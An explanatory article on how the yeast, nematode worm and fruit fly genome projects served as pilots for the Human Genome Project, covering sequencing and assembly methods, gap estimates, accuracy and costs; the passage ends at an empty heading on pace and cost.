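# Sequencing yeast, worm and fly genomes as pilots for the human genome

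## Why did the Human Genome Project begin with small genomes?

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, running from 1990 to 2003, to determine the complete sequence of human DNA. Along the way, biologists sequenced the genomes (all the DNA) of three much simpler organisms: baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*), published in 1996, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in 1998, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, in 2000. These genomes served partly as pilots, smaller projects for learning whether and how to do a larger one. Biologists also wanted the sequences for their own work, which makes it harder to judge how well they did as pilots. That judgement depends on what a small genome could have tested.

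### DNA, genes and reads

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T. It has two strands, with A always paired with T and C with G, so biologists measure its length in base pairs (bp), or letters. A thousand letters make a kilobase (kb), a million a megabase (Mb) and a billion a gigabase (Gb). The human genome has about 3 Gb, spread over 24 kinds of chromosome that range from about 50 Mb to 250 Mb. Sequencing means working out the order of the letters.

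A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. The coding letters are continuous in bacteria, but in mammals they are split into pieces called exons, separated by stretches called introns. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, cuts out the introns and joins the exons into a final message. Introns can be much longer than exons. The human gene for factor VIII, a blood-clotting protein, is 186,000 letters long and has 25 introns, but its final message has only about 9,000 letters. This example comes from the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), in which a committee of biologists recommended the project to the US government. The committee estimated that less than 5 percent of human DNA codes for protein.

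Sequencing methods of the time could handle only a short stretch of DNA at once. Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, developed the dominant method in the 1970s. A chemist copies a piece of DNA many times and adds a small supply of altered letters, each of which stops the copying where it is inserted. This produces copies of every length, and the altered letter at the end of each copy identifies the letter at that position. A gel sorts the copies by length, so reading the end letters from the shortest copy to the longest gives the sequence. Gels in the late 1980s could resolve no more than 250 to 500 letters, which limited the length of a "read", the stretch that one run determines. A single read from the factor VIII gene could easily fall inside one intron and give a biologist no information about the protein.

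Most of the difficulty lay in putting reads together. In assembly, a computer looks for reads whose ends match and joins them into unbroken stretches called contigs. Contigs in a known order, with gaps between them, form a scaffold. Coverage is the average number of reads that contain a given letter. Random reads fall unevenly, so some letters get ten reads and some get none. People then have to close the gaps and correct doubtful letters, in directed work called finishing.

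Finishing was slow, and the amount a project needed depended on the accuracy it wanted. According to the National Research Council, a careful laboratory made about one error in 5,000 letters, but most good workers made one in 1,000. At the higher error rate, about one exon in five would contain an error, since exons are about 200 letters long. The committee thought this tolerable for a first version. Wetterstrand and LoTempio recount in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the project's managers later asked for no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

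### Two strategies, and the trouble with repeats

A laboratory needs plenty of DNA before it can read any of it. Biologists usually get it by cloning, which means inserting a piece of DNA into a bacterium or a yeast cell that copies the piece each time it divides. The copied piece is called a clone. Clones called cosmids hold about 40 kb, bacterial artificial chromosomes (BACs) hold over 100 kb, and yeast artificial chromosomes (YACs) hold even more.

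In clone-by-clone sequencing, biologists first build a physical map, an ordered set of overlapping clones that covers a chromosome. Then, working on one clone at a time, they break it into random fragments, read and assemble the fragments, and finish the sequence. In whole-genome shotgun sequencing, they skip the map, break up the entire genome at once, read the fragments and use a computer to work out their order.

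Skipping the map saves years of work, but repeats, sequences that occur in several near-identical copies, can lead to errors in assembly. In a genome that runs A-R-B-R-C, A, B and C are unique stretches and R is a repeat of 2,000 letters. Each read has 500 letters, so none can span R. The computer finds reads that cross from A into R, reads that lie wholly inside R, and reads that cross from R into B or C. The overlaps don't show whether B or C follows the first copy of R. If the program follows the reads into C, it produces A-R-C, in which every join looks perfect but B is missing from its place. About twice as many reads as usual match R, which is a clue to the error, but coverage also varies by chance.

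Clone-by-clone sequencing avoids the problem whenever the two copies of R lie more than 40 kb apart, because then no cosmid contains both. Within each cosmid, only one sequence leads into the repeat and only one leads out. Copies that sit close together can still cause errors in assembling a single clone, but those errors are confined to a 40 kb stretch whose position is known.

The National Research Council clearly favored sequencing from clones. Its committee wrote that a project on a large genome with many repeats "would not start with short, randomly selected genome fragments", because although this was the easiest way to collect a lot of sequence quickly, it would leave millions of gaps. Opinion was different for very small genomes. *NCHGR Conducts Model Organism Studies* (1991), a survey of the US project's first grants in the January issue of its newsletter, Human Genome News, included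 a plan by Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who had helped to invent DNA sequencing, to sequence a bacterium of about 750 kb without a map. The largest genome completed by then was that of a virus, at 240 kb. According to the article, anything larger than Gilbert's bacterium would need mapping and sequencing piece by piece. Whether a computer could assemble a large genome from random reads was fiercely disputed later in the decade, and the fly project tested it.

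### How many gaps to expect

In 1988 Eric Lander and Michael Waterman published a way to estimate how far random sampling gets. They worked it out for the overlapping clones of a physical map, but the same mathematics applies to reads. Scatter N reads, each L letters long, at random over a genome of G letters. The coverage is

c = NL/G

and the expected number of gaps is about

N × e^(−c)

where e is the constant 2.718.

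A gap follows a read when no other read starts within that read's L letters. The chance that any one read starts outside those letters is 1 − L/G. The chance that all N reads do is (1 − L/G)^N, which is very close to e^(−NL/G), or e^(−c). A gap could follow any of the N reads, so the expected number of gaps is N times this chance, or Ne^(−c).

The formula requires the size of each genome. Dolinski and Botstein, in *Changing perspectives in yeast research nearly a decade after the genome sequence*, put the yeast genome at 0.4 percent of the length of the human genome, the worm's at about 3.3 percent and the fly's at 5.5 percent. The estimate below assumes reads of 500 letters and sixfold coverage.

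| DNA to sequence | Length | Share of human length | Reads for sixfold coverage | Expected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cosmid | 40 kb | 0.001% | 480 | 1 |
| Yeast | 12 Mb | 0.4% | 144,000 | 360 |
| Worm | 100 Mb | 3.3% | 1.2 million | 3,000 |
| Fly | 165 Mb | 5.5% | 2 million | 4,900 |
| Human | 3 Gb | 100% | 36 million | 89,000 |

At a fixed coverage, the number of gaps is proportional to the size of the genome. A team could close 360 gaps by hand, but closing 89,000 would be a far larger job, even though the average gap in this model is only about 83 letters long.

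Increasing coverage to tenfold, which the National Research Council gave as the usual requirement for sequencing fragments at random, reduces the expected number of gaps to about 11 in yeast and 2,700 in the human genome. The human genome would then require 60 million reads instead of 36 million. Onefold coverage would leave about 2.2 million gaps in the human genome, so the committee's warning of "millions of gaps" holds for light sampling. Repeats are the serious objection to random sequencing at high coverage.

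A map does not reduce the number of gaps. Covering the human genome with 40 kb cosmids takes at least 75,000 of them, and at 1.2 gaps each the total is 89,000, the same as without a map. The advantage of clones is that each gap lies within a known clone. A finisher working on one cosmid knows which few contigs belong to it and can go back to the clone in the freezer.

These figures all describe an ideal case. *Physical Mapping Calculators*, a web page that computes such estimates for laboratories, lists the assumptions: the pieces are a random sample of the genome, they all have the same length, the computer detects every sufficient overlap, and there are no repeats or chimeric clones (clones in which two unrelated pieces of DNA have stuck together). Users should expect slower progress than the model predicts. If the computer needs an overlap of 50 letters to join two pieces, the exponent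 drops from 6 to 5.4 and the human estimate rises from 89,000 gaps to about 160,000. Cloning bias does more harm, because some stretches of DNA hardly grow in bacteria and further random reading will not supply them. In 1988 nobody could calculate how far a real genome would depart from the formula, so the only way to find out was to sequence one.

### Three reasons for starting small

One motive was to try out methods and costs. Nobody knew what the human sequence would cost. Wetterstrand and LoTempio trace the first estimate, about $100 million, to a workshop in 1985. Three years later the figure was $3 billion, and that became the budget. The National Research Council had calculated it by assuming that a skilled worker could finish 50,000 to 100,000 letters a year at $1 to $2 a letter. Even at the faster rate, 3 billion letters meant 30,000 years of one person's work. On the same assumptions,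 yeast would take 120 person-years and $12 million, and the worm 1,000 person-years and $100 million. A failure on that scale was affordable. The longest continuous piece of human DNA that anyone had sequenced, around the gene for growth hormone, had 150,000 letters by the Council's count but only 67,000 according to *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the first five-year plan from the agencies that ran the American project, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. The yeast genome was many times longer on either count.

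The National Research Council's committee wanted pilot projects that would sequence about a million continuous letters of DNA and show whether repeats or cloning artifacts would spoil the assembly, and whether biologists would identify new genes correctly. It was confident about the second point because it thought existing computer programs could find virtually all the genes in a sequence, apart from a few short exons. These programs looked for open reading frames, which are stretches with none of the three-letter signals that end a protein. The worm and fly genomes, with their many introns, would be a fair test of whether the committee was right.

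The committee did not tie its million-letter pilots to any of the three species, but the funders later did. By 1991, Human Genome News reported, they were paying for a three-year pilot on 3 million letters of worm DNA, aiming eventually to cut the cost to about 50 cents a letter. The primer *Model Organism Research* later argued more generally that simpler organisms are good models for developing and testing the procedures that the human genome would need. This is plainly true of reading DNA, cloning it and keeping records, but it is true of assembly only to the extent that the small genome has repeats like the human ones.

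Another motive was to make sense of human genes once they were sequenced. In 1988 biologists expected to find about 100,000 of them, most with no known function, and critics predicted a database that nobody could interpret. Simpler organisms could help because of their shared evolution with humans. Hariharan and Haber (2003) describe it as a premise of all such research that most of the important biological processes have stayed essentially the same in humans and simpler organisms. The biologist Jacques Monod reportedly went further, claiming that whatever is true of the bacterium *E. coli* is true of the elephant. If a human gene has a close relative in yeast, a biologist can delete the yeast gene, see what goes wrong in the cell, and get a first idea of what the human gene does.

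Comparing species can also reveal the important parts of DNA that does not code for protein, since evolution tends to preserve them. The National Research Council cited two researchers who had compared 3,500 letters of DNA that control a gene called *engrailed* in two species of fruit fly. They found more than 50 short blocks that were the same in both, and suspected that most were places where regulatory proteins bind. Such comparisons work best between fairly close relatives, and for the human genome the committee looked mainly to the mouse, whose genome is as large as ours, while yeast, worm and fly were meant to help with the genes.

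The official documents gave this second motive the most weight, but it does not explain why the small genomes came first, because a comparison works in either order. Dolinski and Botstein write that the committee, of which Botstein was a member, recommended sequencing the other species "first", but the phrase in the 1988 text is "in parallel". The small genomes came first because the committee put off large-scale human sequencing until the technology improved. NIH and DOE repeated that the human sequence belonged to a later phase, to begin only if methods appeared that could deliver it at a reasonable cost. Yeast and worm did not have to wait for that. Of the scientific arguments, only the wish to test methods and costs favors sequencing the small genomes before the large one.

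The remaining motive was to win the support of biologists, many of whom disliked the project. In *Lessons Learned, Promises Kept*, Tilghman (1996) recalled that in 1988 they complained that the sequence would be impossible to interpret, that the work would be boring, and, most seriously, that it would take money from their own research. Shirley Tilghman, a mouse geneticist who had sat on the committee, called the model organisms (species that biologists study because they are easy to work with and share much of their biology with others) the project's "ace in the hole". They made it a project for biology at large and attracted excellent scientists who would never have joined an effort in human genetics alone. They also produced early results. She contrasted this with the superconducting supercollider, an American particle accelerator that many physicists believed had failed politically because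 it could produce no results until it was switched on.

Tilghman was praising a decision she had helped make, to an audience of genome researchers, so her account deserves some skepticism. But yeast geneticists did want the yeast sequence, whatever happened to the human one, and they didn't consider it a pilot. A project can fully satisfy its own research community while teaching little about human DNA, or the reverse.

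### How biologists chose the species

The committee's list included the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, the worm, the fly, the mouse and possibly a plant. According to Dolinski and Botstein, yeast, the worm and the fly were chosen because their genomes were much smaller than the human one and each already had a large and successful community of geneticists. These geneticists had also shown that many of the proteins behind basic cell functions were much the same in all organisms whose cells have a nucleus, from yeast to humans.

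Yeast was the obvious first choice because it is single-celled but has a nucleus and much of the internal machinery of a human cell, and biologists understood the links between its genes and its biochemistry better than in any other such organism. The fly had a long record in genetics. In 1980 Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus had searched fly mutants for the genes that lay out the embryo, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. Even so, the grants that Human Genome News described in January 1991 went to yeast, the worm, the mouse and two bacteria, but not to the fly.

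Sydney Brenner chose the worm in 1965 for studies of development and the nervous system because it has a simple anatomy and predictable behaviour and is easy to breed for genetics. His colleagues traced the lineage of all 959 body cells in the adult and mapped the individual connections in its nervous system. In the early 1980s, aiming to be just as thorough, they began a physical map of the genome, at first from cosmids and later also from YACs. The map was useful long before anyone sequenced the genome, because a worm biologist who had located a mutation could request the clone that contained it.

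By 1989 the worm's map was nearly complete. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, then headed the National Center for Human Genome Research, the NIH body in charge of the project, and had to decide which species it would fund. The organisms he chose became known as the project's "Security Council". According to Hillier, Coulson and colleagues in *Genomics in C. elegans*, the map helped convince him to include the worm. Several of them had built the map, and their source is a book that one of them co-wrote, so this is the worm biologists' own account. It is plausible, because clone-by-clone sequencing requires a map, and the worm, an animal with a nervous system, had one that was almost ready.

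Watson and the committee favoured well-studied organisms with small genomes, and the worm's genome was already mapped. Similarity to human proteins mattered in the choice, but similarity in the rest of the DNA, such as its repeats or the distance between genes, played no visible part.

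## What did the yeast project test?

Yeast sequencing started in Europe, and American laboratories joined later. In 1989 André Goffeau, a yeast biologist at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium who also worked for the European Commission, organised a group of laboratories to sequence one of yeast's 16 chromosomes as a trial. Nobody knew whether dozens of laboratories could produce one long sequence together, what it would cost, or how many errors it would contain.

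### Chromosome III, the pilot within the pilot

According to *The Reference Genome Sequence of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Engel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2013), the organisers picked chromosome III because biologists already had clones and a physical map of it. At 315 kb, it was longer than any continuous piece of DNA sequenced before. The organisers divided it into overlapping fragments of about 10 kb and sent them to 35 laboratories in ten countries, roughly one fragment each. Each laboratory could use any method, as long as it met the group's agreed standards.

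Stephen Oliver, a British yeast geneticist, coordinated the work. Oliver (2022), in *From Petri Plates to Petri Nets, a revolution in yeast biology*, recalled that machines produced only 7 percent of the sequence. People did the rest by hand, along with most of the assembly. *The complete DNA sequence of yeast chromosome III* (1992), published in May, reported the first complete sequence of a chromosome from any organism.

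Sequencing the chromosome was slow and expensive. CORDIS's *BAP and BRIDGE*, a notice from the European Commission's research database, counted 147 researchers who worked on it during 1990 and 1991, or about 1,100 finished letters per person per year. The National Research Council had assumed 50,000 to 100,000. The comparison is a bit unfair, because many of the 147 must have had other work and some were still learning the methods. Winnacker (1992), in *A Milestone in Genome Sequencing*, put the price at about 10 German marks a letter, or roughly $6 at the time, while the Council had assumed $1 to $2.

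The trial did ease one of the Council's worries, that cloning might damage the DNA. Collins, Dershowitz and colleagues (1994), in *A physical comparison of chromosome III in six strains*, cut the clones with enzymes that recognise particular six-letter sequences. Based on the published sequence, they expected cuts at 506 places, and all but four appeared. This kind of test is good at catching large mistakes, such as a missing piece or two pieces in the wrong order, but poor at catching single wrong letters, because the 506 sites cover only about 1 percent of the chromosome.

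Another weakness was that the chromosome III clones came from four related laboratory strains, so the published sequence matched no single yeast cell. In the late 1990s, two European laboratories sequenced the whole chromosome again from one strain.

### The other fifteen chromosomes

After chromosome III was sequenced, CORDIS forecast that the whole genome would be finished by 2000, but the project finished in April 1996. *Life with 6000 Genes* (Goffeau, Barrell and colleagues, 1996), the paper that announced the genome, reported that the remaining 11.8 Mb took four years, and that the laboratories completed more than 6 Mb of it in 1995 alone. At that pace, sequencing chromosome III would have taken less than three weeks.

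The sequencing sped up partly because more people worked on it. The European group had 32 laboratories for chromosomes II and XI, then 56, and then 74 in the last stage. Large sequencing centres also joined. James Watson had set up two in the United States, at Stanford and at Washington University in St Louis. The others were the Sanger Centre in England, McGill University in Montreal and the RIKEN institute in Japan.

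With so many groups at work, there was a risk that several would sequence the same DNA. In 1993 they made what Goffeau called a gentleman's agreement to divide the genome among themselves instead of competing. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Team Completes DNA Sequence of Yeast* (1996) quotes him as saying that the groups did not claim territory, and that several times they reassigned fragments according to what each team could manage. Yeast suited this arrangement because its genome is small and divided into many chromosomes, which let the coordinators assign whole chromosomes or large parts of them.

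Stanford and Washington University sequenced about 21 percent of the yeast genome, or 2.5 Mb, with money from the American human genome program. Its managers wanted to make sequencing more efficient and treated yeast as practice. *Yeast Sequencing*, a history of the project by García-Sancho, Lowe and colleagues (2022), explains that the European Commission instead wanted to strengthen European biotechnology companies and get laboratories in different member states working together. More than half of the yeast sequence was therefore not meant mainly as a pilot for the human genome, although it can still serve as evidence about how to run one.

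### The network and the factory

Goffeau and colleagues described two ways of working, called the "network" and the "factory". The network was the European group, in which 92 laboratories over the years produced 55 percent of the sequence. Five medium-sized and large centres produced the other 45 percent. The average network laboratory contributed about 70 kb, and the average centre about 1.1 Mb.

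In the network, a coordinator for each chromosome sent cosmids to laboratories, which sequenced them by whatever method they chose. The laboratories were often small groups of yeast biologists who had asked for a region because they were studying a gene in it. Each laboratory sent its results to the Martinsried Institute for Protein Sequences, near Munich, where staff compared them with overlapping sequence from other laboratories and assembled the full sequence using the physical map. Coordinators gave later cosmids to the groups that had done good work. A laboratory usually had about a year to use its own data before they were published.

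The centres automated as much as they could and employed specialists who, according to Goffeau and colleagues, might never have worked with yeast. The centres put their unfinished data on the web every day and corrected it as they went, while the network released only data its members believed to be final.

The European network kept up, although some observers had expected it to fail. When four partners shared chromosome XVI, the Europeans delivered their 300 kb as quickly as the others. Goffeau and colleagues credited coordination over the internet, competitive team spirit among the small laboratories, and the skill that several of them acquired. The most productive of these laboratories finished 200 kb a year with two or three people and almost no automation. At 67,000 to 100,000 letters per person a year, the best manual sequencers eventually reached the rate that the National Research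 Council had assumed in 1988 for a skilled worker.

The two sides helped each other, so this was not a controlled experiment. García-Sancho and colleagues found that two small German sequencing companies from the network, GATC and Genotype, also worked on chromosomes XII and XVI, where large centres led the sequencing. When the centres ran into repeats, they turned to yeast specialists. Horst Feldmann of Munich helped them interpret mobile elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and Ed Louis of Oxford supplied clones from the ends of chromosomes. The centres' 45 percent therefore depended partly on the network's expertise, and nobody knows how well they would have done without it.

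### How accurate was the sequence?

The project tested accuracy directly by having a large centre and the European network sequence the same 170 kb of chromosome XII and comparing the results. Goffeau and colleagues reported one to two errors per 100 kb for each group, or about two or three across the 170 kb. They also estimated that the whole published genome still contained three errors per 10 kb. The table compares both figures with the standards described earlier.

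| Sequence | Errors per 100 kb |
|---|---|
| Most good laboratories in 1988 | 100 |
| A careful laboratory in 1988 | 20 |
| Whole yeast genome, 1996 estimate | 30 |
| Test stretch of chromosome XII, each group | 1 to 2 |
| Limit later set for the human genome | 10 |

The yeast genome as a whole had about 3,600 errors in 12 Mb, three times the rate allowed by the later human standard, although the test stretch would easily have met that standard.

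Goffeau and colleagues gave no reason for this difference, which is at least fifteenfold. One likely cause is that the groups took more care than usual over DNA that they knew someone else was sequencing. Another is that the genome-wide estimate includes chromosomes from the early years, when the network was less practised. The test may also have missed some errors, because comparing two sequences reveals only the places where they disagree, and some stretches of DNA fold up on a gel in ways that lead everyone to misread them identically. Whichever explanation is right, the 170 kb test is good evidence that the network and the centres could work equally well, but poor evidence of how accurate the published sequence was on average.

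Engel and colleagues used newer machines to sequence the genome again in 2010, from a single yeast colony, and compared the result with the version then in use. An average yeast gene has about 1,400 coding letters, so if the estimate of three errors per 10 kb was right, about a third of the genes should have contained at least one error in 1996. The new sequence changed only about 4 percent of genes. But the database's curators had issued 95 corrected versions of individual chromosomes in the meantime, so the estimate may have been right for 1996, with most of the errors corrected by 2010. Engel and colleagues judged the original quality to be very high whichever method a laboratory had used, and they found no link between the method and the number of regions that needed changing. This supports the result from chromosome XII with much more DNA.

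A comparison of the two main strains used in the project found that they differ at about four letters in every 100 kb. These differences outnumber the sequencing errors at the accuracy found in the chromosome XII test, so improving the accuracy further would have been of little use unless all the DNA came from one strain.

These error rates apply only to the DNA that the project sequenced. Goffeau and colleagues called the genome complete except for a set of identical repeated genes totaling 1.3 Mb, about a tenth of the genome. Nearly all of this is a single block on chromosome XII, where a 9 kb unit occurs at least 140 times in a row. A 40 kb cosmid holds only about four copies of the unit. Most cosmids from the block contain nothing else, so their overlaps can't show their order. Leaving the block out did little harm to yeast biology, because the copies are the same. But yeast was an easy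 test of the repeat problem, because it has few of the repeats that are common in the human genome and the project skipped its worst block.

### Costs, clones and the move to large centres

The European Commission paid its laboratories by results. According to CORDIS, in the later stages it paid 2 ECU for every finished letter that the coordinators approved, so a laboratory earned about 80,000 ECU for a cosmid of 40,000 letters. The ECU, the forerunner of the euro, was worth a little more than a dollar. This rate had fallen as the project went on, which kept the laboratories under pressure to work faster.

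The full cost was higher, because the Commission also had to pay for coordinators, clones and data handling. CORDIS's *Complete yeast genome unravelled by EU-funded research* reports that the Commission spent 17.1 million ECU on its 55 percent of the genome, or about 2.6 ECU (a little over $3) a letter. A recent review, *Uncorking wine yeast genomics from grape to glass*, estimates that the entire project cost $30 million to $40 million, or $2.50 to $3.30 a letter. The two figures are similar, and both are above the National Research Council's forecast. At $3 a letter, the human genome would have cost $9 billion, three times its budget.

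But the price was falling. Goffeau and colleagues were confident that sequencing 10 Mb in a year for less than $5 million would soon be routine. That meant less than 50 cents a letter, the target that the American funders had set for the worm, and would bring the human genome down to $1.5 billion. This was a forecast, and they warned that it was hard to tell whether similar figures for bacteria covered the full cost or only the extra cost of one more genome.

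The main reason for caution is that the yeast project had a head start on its clones. Goffeau and colleagues thought a major factor in its unexpected speed was the existence of two well-organised cosmid libraries, collections of clones that together covered the yeast genome with almost no gaps. They wrote that building such a library for a genome of more than 6 Mb takes a long time, and that filling the gaps between clones is tedious and occasionally impossible. Plans for genomes of 10 to 100 Mb almost always underestimated the cost of this work. Yeast biologists had done much of it before the main sequencing began, and Washington University had led the work on a physical map in the late 1980s. The four years for 11.8 Mb therefore measure how fast people can sequence a genome that is already mapped, and a human project would also have to build the map.

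In its announcement, the National Human Genome Research Institute instead credited large-scale automation, brought in by the American and British laboratories, with helping to finish the genome about two years earlier than the scientists had predicted. The institute had paid for much of that automation, so it had a reason to emphasise it. Automation probably helped less than the institute suggested, at least until near the end of the project. Goffeau had calculated that sequencing by hand remained faster until about 1996, and GATC and Genotype worked without automatic sequencers until the middle of the decade.

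Even so, Goffeau and colleagues doubted that small laboratories would have a large part in future genome projects. They did not explain why, but the amount of sequencing required is reason enough. They expected the human sequence around 2005. To produce 3 Gb in the remaining nine years, the world's laboratories would have to finish about 330 Mb a year, more than 50 times the yeast project's output in its best year. Even if every small laboratory worked as fast as the best in the network, more than 1,600 would be needed, all supplied with clones and checked by coordinators. Goffeau and colleagues predicted that large centres would do most of the sequencing and call on small laboratories for difficult regions, as they had called on Feldmann and Louis.

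## What did the worm project test?

The worm project first had to put its clones in order, whereas the yeast groups had started with theirs almost in order. The worm genome was also eight times as long as yeast's, with many more introns and repeats. Two groups did most of the mapping and sequencing. John Sulston led one in Cambridge, at the Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology and later at the Sanger Centre, and Robert Waterston led the other at Washington University in St Louis.

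### Building the map

John Sulston and Alan Coulson began with random cosmids, each holding worm DNA from an unknown place in the genome. To find out which ones overlapped, they took a "fingerprint" of each. They cut the cosmid with enzymes that recognize particular short sequences, sorted the pieces by length on a gel, and stored the lengths in a computer. Two cosmids that share a stretch of DNA also share the pieces that come from it, so if many lengths match, the cosmids probably overlap. Coulson, Sulston and colleagues reported in *Toward a physical map of the genome of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* that by 1986 they had 860 clusters of clones, between 35 and 350 kb long, which covered about 60 percent of the genome.

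Unrelated cosmids sometimes share a few fragment lengths by chance, so the computer has to find many matches before it joins two cosmids. As a result, it misses short overlaps. Adding more cosmids helps because a new one may overlap both of the others enough to link them, unless the DNA there fails to grow in bacteria.

*Genome linking with yeast artificial chromosomes* (Coulson, Waterston and colleagues, 1988) reports that the fingerprinting reached its practical limit in 1987, with 17,500 cosmids still forming some 700 contigs. At the sixfold coverage the groups reported, Lander and Waterman's formula predicts only about 43 gaps if the computer detects every overlap. If it detects only overlaps of half a cosmid or more, the formula's exponent drops from 6 to 3 and the prediction rises to about 870. The number of contigs alone therefore doesn't prove that any DNA was missing.

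Hybridisation gave better evidence. A biologist labels DNA from the end of a contig and washes it over a library of clones, where it sticks to any clone that contains the same sequence. This can find a bridging clone even if the overlap is too short for fingerprints to reveal. *Genome Sequence of the Nematode C. elegans*, which the two groups published jointly as the C. elegans Sequencing Consortium (1998), reports that in most cases the search found no bridging cosmid, as some worm DNA was absent from the libraries.

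The Cambridge group had planned to link the contigs with very long pieces cut straight from worm DNA, but geneticists at Waterston's university, including Maynard Olson, had developed a better tool, the YAC. A YAC carries 50 to 1,000 kb of foreign DNA, together with the parts that a yeast cell needs to copy it like one of its own chromosomes. Both the greater length and the change of host helped. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project, explains that YACs have different biases from cosmids, so DNA missing from one library may be present in the other.

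Waterston had joined the mapping partly by accident. According to yourgenome's *Giants in genomics*, he came to Cambridge on sabbatical in the mid-1980s, and the only free space was in the room where Sulston and Coulson were starting the map. After he went home, the two laboratories continued it together. The YACs quickly closed most of the gaps, and by 1989 the map was nearly complete. Years later, when the groups sequenced the YACs, they found that some of the new links were wrong and had to rearrange parts of the map.

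Even the share of the genome that the cosmids covered was uncertain. In 1988 Coulson and colleagues put it at 90 to 95 percent, but by 1995 the accepted figure was about 80 percent. Most of the drop probably reflects a new estimate of the genome's size, which rose from 80 Mb to 100 Mb, according to Waterston, Sulston and Coulson in *The Genome*. Ninety to 95 percent of 80 Mb is 72 to 76 Mb, or about three-quarters of 100 Mb.

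The map stayed useful to worm biologists after the sequencing was over. According to *Nematode Functional Genomics* (2000), the Sanger Centre was still sending them about 500 of the mapped clones a month.

### From a cosmid to a finished sequence

The groups used the map to choose a tiling path, a row of clones that covers a chromosome with as little overlap as is practical. They compared fingerprints to pick the cosmids, and neighbours overlapped by 25 percent on average. A 40 kb cosmid therefore added only about 30 kb of new sequence, so the groups had to sequence a third more DNA than the path contained. But the overlaps also let them check one clone against another. One cosmid had lost a large hairpin, a stretch of DNA that folds back on itself, and they noticed only because its neighbour still had it.

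Berks (1995), writing for both groups in *The C. elegans Genome Sequencing Project*, described the next step, the shotgun phase. Technicians broke each cosmid at random into pieces of 1.3 to 2 kb and inserted the pieces into M13, a virus that grows in bacteria. Machines then read several hundred letters from one end of each piece. The pieces were two to four times as long as a read so that they could span gaps between contigs. A finisher could often close a gap by reading more of a piece already in the freezer that stretched across it.

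Before assembly, the groups screened out reads that came from the bacteria, from M13 or from the cosmid's own carrier DNA. By 1995 they were assembling the rest with PHRAP, a program by Phil Green that the human project later used. Many programs trim the far end of each read, where it is less reliable, but PHRAP used the full length, which gave it more sequence to search for overlaps.

Berks put the final coverage of a cosmid at about fivefold. With 500-letter reads, the formula predicts two or three gaps in each cosmid, or roughly 7,000 across the 2,527 cosmids the groups eventually sequenced. People had to close these gaps one at a time. Software gradually took over some of the editing and the choice of which pieces to read again, but in 1998 the Consortium still said finishing needed substantial manual effort.

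Many of the hard gaps came from inverted repeats, in which a sequence is soon followed by a reversed copy of itself. The two copies can pair and fold a single strand into a hairpin. Berks found one inverted repeat about every 5 kb, or eight in an average cosmid. M13 carries its DNA as a single strand, and pieces with these repeats often failed to grow in it, so parts of some cosmids had no reads. The groups looked for the missing DNA in carriers that hold it as a double strand. Halfway through the project they added plasmids, small rings of double-stranded DNA that bacteria copy, which greatly improved coverage of these regions.

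Some gaps remained even when a clone spanned them, because a hairpin can also stop the sequencing reaction. A finisher then broke the clone into fragments of 500 letters or fewer. Some of the breaks fell inside the hairpin, and a fragment with only half of the hairpin could no longer fold.

Repeats could also cause assembly errors that left no gap. To detect these errors, the groups cut most of the cosmids with enzymes and compared the fragments with those predicted from the assembled sequence, as Collins and colleagues did for yeast chromosome III. If PHRAP had merged two neighbouring copies of a 2 kb repeat, for example, the real fragment would be at least 2 kb longer than the predicted one. The digests also revealed DNA lost during the shotgun phase. In one cosmid, 400 letters were missing from every M13 read. The digest showed that the assembled sequence was too short, and the groups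 recovered the missing piece in plasmids.

A digest can show that the sequence matches the cosmid, but the cosmid may differ from the worm's own DNA. At first the groups checked for such differences with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA straight from the animal. They stopped because PCR failed more often than the clones were wrong. They then relied mostly on overlaps between clones, which revealed a small number of cloning errors. This check could miss a deletion in the middle of a cosmid, where no neighbouring clone overlapped it, although the Consortium thought there were few such deletions.

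The Consortium considered such defects an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding long-range confusion in the assembly. Repeats could cause such confusion. For example, Hillier and colleagues describe a 108 kb repeat whose two copies lie side by side and differ in only ten places. Most 500-letter reads from it contain none of those differences, so the groups relied on knowing which clone each read came from to tell the copies apart.

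The groups also met a higher standard of accuracy than the yeast project. They compared their sequence with DNA that other laboratories had sequenced, and found that almost all of it had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, compared with an estimated three in 10,000 for yeast in 1996. They accepted a lower standard in a few regions, mainly long repeats, and marked them. After publication they corrected about 200 single letters and 20 larger faults, mostly in the early work. That is very few for 97 Mb, but they found many of these faults by comparing the sequence with RNA from active genes, so the count is a poor guide to errors in the DNA between genes.

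### The fifth of the genome that needed YACs

Sequencing began in the middle of the chromosomes, where cosmids covered the DNA well and biologists had already located many genes. This was sensible because it gave worm biologists the most useful sequence early, but it also meant that the early figures for speed and cost came from the easiest part of the genome. The groups postponed the roughly 20 percent that had been cloned only in YACs, and as late as 1995 Berks wrote that their strategy for it was still evolving.

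When the groups ran out of cosmids, they tried fosmids. A fosmid holds about as much DNA as a cosmid, but each bacterium keeps only one copy, which makes the DNA less likely to rearrange. Fosmids bridged a third of the gaps in the central regions and very few in the outer ones. Long-range PCR bridged some of the remaining central gaps. For the rest, the groups had to sequence the YACs directly.

A YAC is hard to sequence because it sits among yeast chromosomes. A 300 kb YAC makes up only about 2.5 percent of the DNA in its cell. A gel that separates very long molecules can isolate most of the YAC, but some yeast DNA comes along, so the shotgun phase produces a mix of yeast and worm reads. The groups had explored YAC sequencing early on but put it off until they had the complete yeast sequence. A computer could then compare every read with the yeast genome and discard the ones that matched.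 The yeast genome thus helped to finish the worm genome, and the groups could plan on this because other people were already sequencing yeast.

Nearly all the DNA in the YACs grew in bacteria once researchers had broken it into short fragments, even though the same regions were missing from the cosmid and fosmid libraries. The Consortium called this crucial to the success of the YAC sequencing, and nobody could have counted on it beforehand. The digests were harder to interpret for YACs than for cosmids, which weakened one of the main checks. But many YACs overlapped cosmids over long distances, and the sequences disagreed in few places. In most of those places, the cosmid had rearranged.

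### Pace and cost

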